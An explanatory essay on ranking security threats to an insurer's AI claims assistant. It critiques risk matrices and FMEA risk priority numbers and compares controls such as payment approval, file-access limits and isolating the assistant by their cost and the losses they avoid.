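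OWASP's 2026 list would rank the four threats in the order A, C, D, B. It would rank them the same way for any company that faced them, which is one reason NIST doubts that general priorities work.

### What is wrong with risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The insurer's matrix has the same problem. The grades alone reveal only a range for each expected loss:

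| Threat | Lowest expected loss its grades allow | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | €10,000 | No limit |
| B | Almost nothing | €50,000 |
| C | €50,000 | No limit |
| D | €20,000 | €1 million |

Of the six possible pairs, only B and C have ranges that do not overlap. Someone who saw the grades but not the original estimates could therefore be sure of only one ranking, that C was worse than B.

Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as the insurer's does with D and C. Cox found that they can be "worse than useless" when likelihood tends to fall as severity rises. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random order would then give better results. Even crude grades will usually put a threat first if it is both more likely and more harmful than another, but if it is more likely and less harmful, the correct order depends on the size of both differences, and grades discard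 most of that information. Security threats often follow this pattern, with many small frauds and few large breaches.

Cox's objection to severity grades is harder to fix, because the cost of an incident is uncertain. Suppose nine leaks out of ten would cost the insurer €500,000 and the tenth would cost €25.5 million. An assessor could reasonably grade the average cost, which is still €3 million and earns a 5, or the cost of a typical leak, which earns a 4. With a 4, C would drop to third place with a score of 8.

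Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found further problems with risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their work, which looked at 30 papers that used matrices. In five of these, a low score meant a high risk. Reversing the scales in this way can change the ranking. If the insurer made 1 the worst grade, A and C would share first place with a score of 4, and D would fall from first to third with a score of 6.

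Small changes to the cut-offs can matter as much. If the insurer moved the cut-off between likelihood grades 2 and 3 from 0.2 to 0.08 a year, C would score 15 and rank first. JPT notes that there is no scientific method for choosing cut-offs, so many companies use the ones in their internal guidance.

The top grade also has no upper limit. In JPT's example, a matrix treats a loss of $20 million the same as one of $50 billion. For an AI system, the likelihood scale may be the bigger concern, because attackers can automate their attempts. If threat A rose from 20 to 2,000 false payments a year, its matrix score would still be 10, even though it would cost the insurer €4 million, far more than the other three threats combined.

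Some of these problems come from multiplying grades on scales where each step means roughly five or ten times as much. Adding such grades approximates expected loss better. For the insurer, the sums are 7 for A, C and D, and 5 for B. The matrix would no longer put D ahead of C, but it could not rank the top three threats against each other.

### How people read a matrix

A matrix may still be worth using if it helps people understand risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it does in two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw two imaginary flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks. In the first experiment, people who saw an ordinary matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people who read the text averaged 7.2, a difference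 that could be due to chance.

The second experiment changed the labels on the scales. Each step stood for a risk five times as large as the one before. Some participants saw the steps numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary numbers and 10.4 with the multiples of five. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that participants could answer by reading the new labels. On a broader measure that included easier questions, matrices also did somewhat better than text this time.

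*The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet also from the Winton Centre, recommends a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk rises, and reports that people who used it answered about 11 of the 18 questions correctly. The shape probably contributed little, because people with an ordinary grid and equally good labels averaged 10.9 in the second experiment.

The insurer could easily improve the scales by relabelling them. The participants were not security specialists, but many of the managers who approve security budgets aren't either. However, better labels would not restore the information that the grades discard. Multiplying the new labels gives A, C and D the same score of 3,125.

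### What is wrong with FMEA numbers

In an ordinary FMEA, engineers grade each factor from 1 to 10. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the three scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, so some very different problems receive the same number. In his example from the car industry, a dangerous failure that strikes without warning and a flaw in a car's finish both score 360. Both affect about one vehicle in three, but engineers have a fair chance of catching the dangerous failure before production and no chance of catching the flaw in the finish. The insurer's five-point scales have 125 combinations and only 30 products, which is how B and C tied at 20 even though C's expected loss is almost 19 times as large.

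Wheeler's main objection is that the grades show only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the grades has no clear meaning. The steps between grades can also be uneven. In the car industry's occurrence table in *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020), going from 9 to 10 doubles the probability of a failure, from 5% to 10%, while going from 3 to 4 multiplies it by ten, from 0.001% to 0.01%.

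Maisano and colleagues list other common criticisms. The method treats the three factors as equally important without justification, and the final number hides any disagreement among the experts who chose the grades.

Wheeler suggests writing the three grades side by side, with severity first, instead of multiplying them. For the insurer this gives C 522, D 432, B 415 and A 253. The order of C and D now matches their expected losses. But A comes last, even though it costs 2.5 times as much a year as B, because severity always outweighs occurrence. A would stay last even at 2,000 false payments a year. One of Wheeler's readers raised the same difficulty, asking whether a problem coded 811 is worse than one coded 799.

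According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, American and German car industry bodies dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook in April 2019. They replaced it with a table that assigns a high, medium or low "action priority" to each combination of grades and gives most weight to severity.

The two systems can rank the same failures differently. In *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, Komatina, Marinković and colleagues (2025) studied a factory that sews leather for car interiors and found one failure with a higher number than another but a lower action priority. They also argue that a team can't use either system to decide what to do first. Sixteen of the factory's 27 failures had high or medium priority, so the team still had to put those in order.

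### The case for using grades anyway

One reply to these criticisms is that grades are all a team has when data are scarce. Wheeler partly agrees, telling a reader that working through an FMEA before production can reveal something the team has overlooked and is better than doing nothing. Another reader finds the method useful for recording what team members know about possible failures. These are good reasons to discuss failures and write down the grades, but they don't justify multiplying the grades together.

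Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. However, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions, so companies that rely on them are largely assuming that they help.

Scarce data are also less of a reason to use grades instead of ranges than they seem. To give D a likelihood grade of 3, someone must already believe that it happens between once in five years and once a year. The team could use that range directly. An expert can show how uncertain an estimate is by widening the range, as von der Assen and colleagues argue, but a single grade hides that uncertainty.

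Often the team doesn't need an exact figure. C has a higher expected loss than D if leaks happen more than 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. The insurer's staff may not know whether the true figure is 0.08 or 0.15, but they may well agree that it is above 0.04. That is enough to rank C above D if they are reasonably confident in the other estimates.

If the main purpose of grading is to prompt discussion, the method should show where people disagree. Maisano and colleagues have each expert rank the failures alone, leaving out any they don't know enough about. A statistical procedure then combines the rankings into a score for each failure, with a measure of its uncertainty. The insurer could ask its security, claims and legal staff to rank the four threats this way. If the lawyers put C first and the claims staff put A first, their reasons would be worth hearing before anyone averaged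 the rankings.

Grades therefore seem most useful for a first sort. With a hundred threats, the insurer could use them to pick out ten or fifteen and then make monetary estimates for only those. It should recheck any threat that falls just below the cutoff, because a slightly different boundary might have included it.

### Which control to buy

The choice of defences also depends on cost, because the worst threat may be expensive to reduce and a lesser one cheap. Suppose the insurer considers two controls, again with invented figures. The first limits how many customer files each account can open, which would halve the cost of a leak. The second requires an employee to approve any payment to a new bank account, which would stop 90% of false payments.

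| | Limit on opening files | Approval of new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reduced | C | A |
| Yearly cost | €30,000 | €5,000 |
| Yearly loss avoided | €150,000 | €36,000 |
| Net gain | €120,000 | €31,000 |
| Loss avoided per euro | €5.00 | €7.20 |

The file limit has the larger net gain, but the approval check has the larger return per euro. If the insurer can afford both, it should buy both and gain €151,000 a year. With a budget of €30,000, it should buy the file limit. If it chose by return per euro, it would buy the approval check and have €25,000 left, which is too little for the file limit. Return per euro works better when a company is choosing among many small controls and can spend nearly all of its budget whatever it picks.

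Cox warns that the categories in a risk matrix cannot guide spending effectively. Here, the matrix score would fall only for the control that saves less. The approval check would reduce false payments from 20 to 2 a year, saving €36,000, and lower A's score from 10 to 8. The file limit would reduce the cost of a leak from €3 million to €1.5 million and save €150,000, but C's score would stay at 10 because both costs are grade 5.

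The estimates do not have to be precise here either. At €3 million a leak, the file limit pays for itself if leaks happen more than once in 50 years. The approval check pays for itself if there would be at least three false payments a year without it. The insurer could check a sample of last year's payments to see whether false payments are that common.

Komatina and colleagues rank repairs by cost-effectiveness, duration and disruption to production, as well as by the FMEA number. The insurer might start with the approval check because it can be introduced within days, even though the file limit will eventually save more. The insurer should also consider the inconvenience to honest customers who have changed banks. The team in Komatina and colleagues' study graded the extra factors in words such as "low" and "high", so the ranking still depends on judgement.

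People may also value two equal reductions in risk differently. Sutherland and colleagues asked participants to choose between making a flood one grade less likely and making it one grade less harmful, at the same price. Participants slightly preferred to reduce the harm. That preference makes sense for an insurer that could not survive a very large loss.

### One control for several assets

Analysts who match each threat with its own control can undervalue a control that works against several threats. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish between assets that are valuable in themselves and those that matter because they protect, or lead to, something else. For example, an attacker who wants to steal encrypted personal data needs both the data and the key. The key has no value on its own, but guarding it protects every file encrypted with it.

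The insurer's assistant is a similar case, because an attacker who controls the software around it can reach many other assets. Suppose the insurer could isolate the assistant for €40,000 a year by running it under an account with very few permissions:

| Asset | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|
| Customer files | The assistant can open only the claim it is working on |
| Document index | The assistant can search it but not edit it |
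| Tuned weights | The assistant's software can load them but not change them |
| Payment credentials | A separate program holds them and enforces the €2,000 limit |

Suppose also that isolation would halve the expected losses from C and D. If we count only the losses from compromised libraries, isolation would avoid €60,000 for a net gain of €20,000, so it looks worse than the approval check. If we also count the losses from leaks, it would avoid €210,000 for a net gain of €170,000, more than either of the other controls.

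The savings from each control depend on which others are already in place. If the insurer already had the file limit, C's expected loss would be down to €150,000, and isolation would halve it. Isolation would therefore avoid €75,000 of losses from leaks and €60,000 from libraries, for a net gain of €95,000. The real gain might be even lower, because both controls restrict access to the same files. The team should therefore recalculate the remaining losses after choosing each control.

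| Threat | Expected loss before | With all three controls |
|---|---|---|
| A. Prompt injection | €40,000 | €4,000 |
| B. Poisoned data | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| C. Leak of files | €300,000 | €75,000 |
| D. Compromised library | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| Total | €476,000 | €155,000 |

The three controls would cost €75,000 a year and avoid up to €321,000 of losses. None of them reduces B, because isolating the assistant does not reveal whether someone altered the past claims before fine-tuning. On these figures, a control that works only against B is worth at most €16,000 a year. Tracking dataset versions might cost less than that, and it would also help the insurer rebuild the model after a compromised library damaged it.
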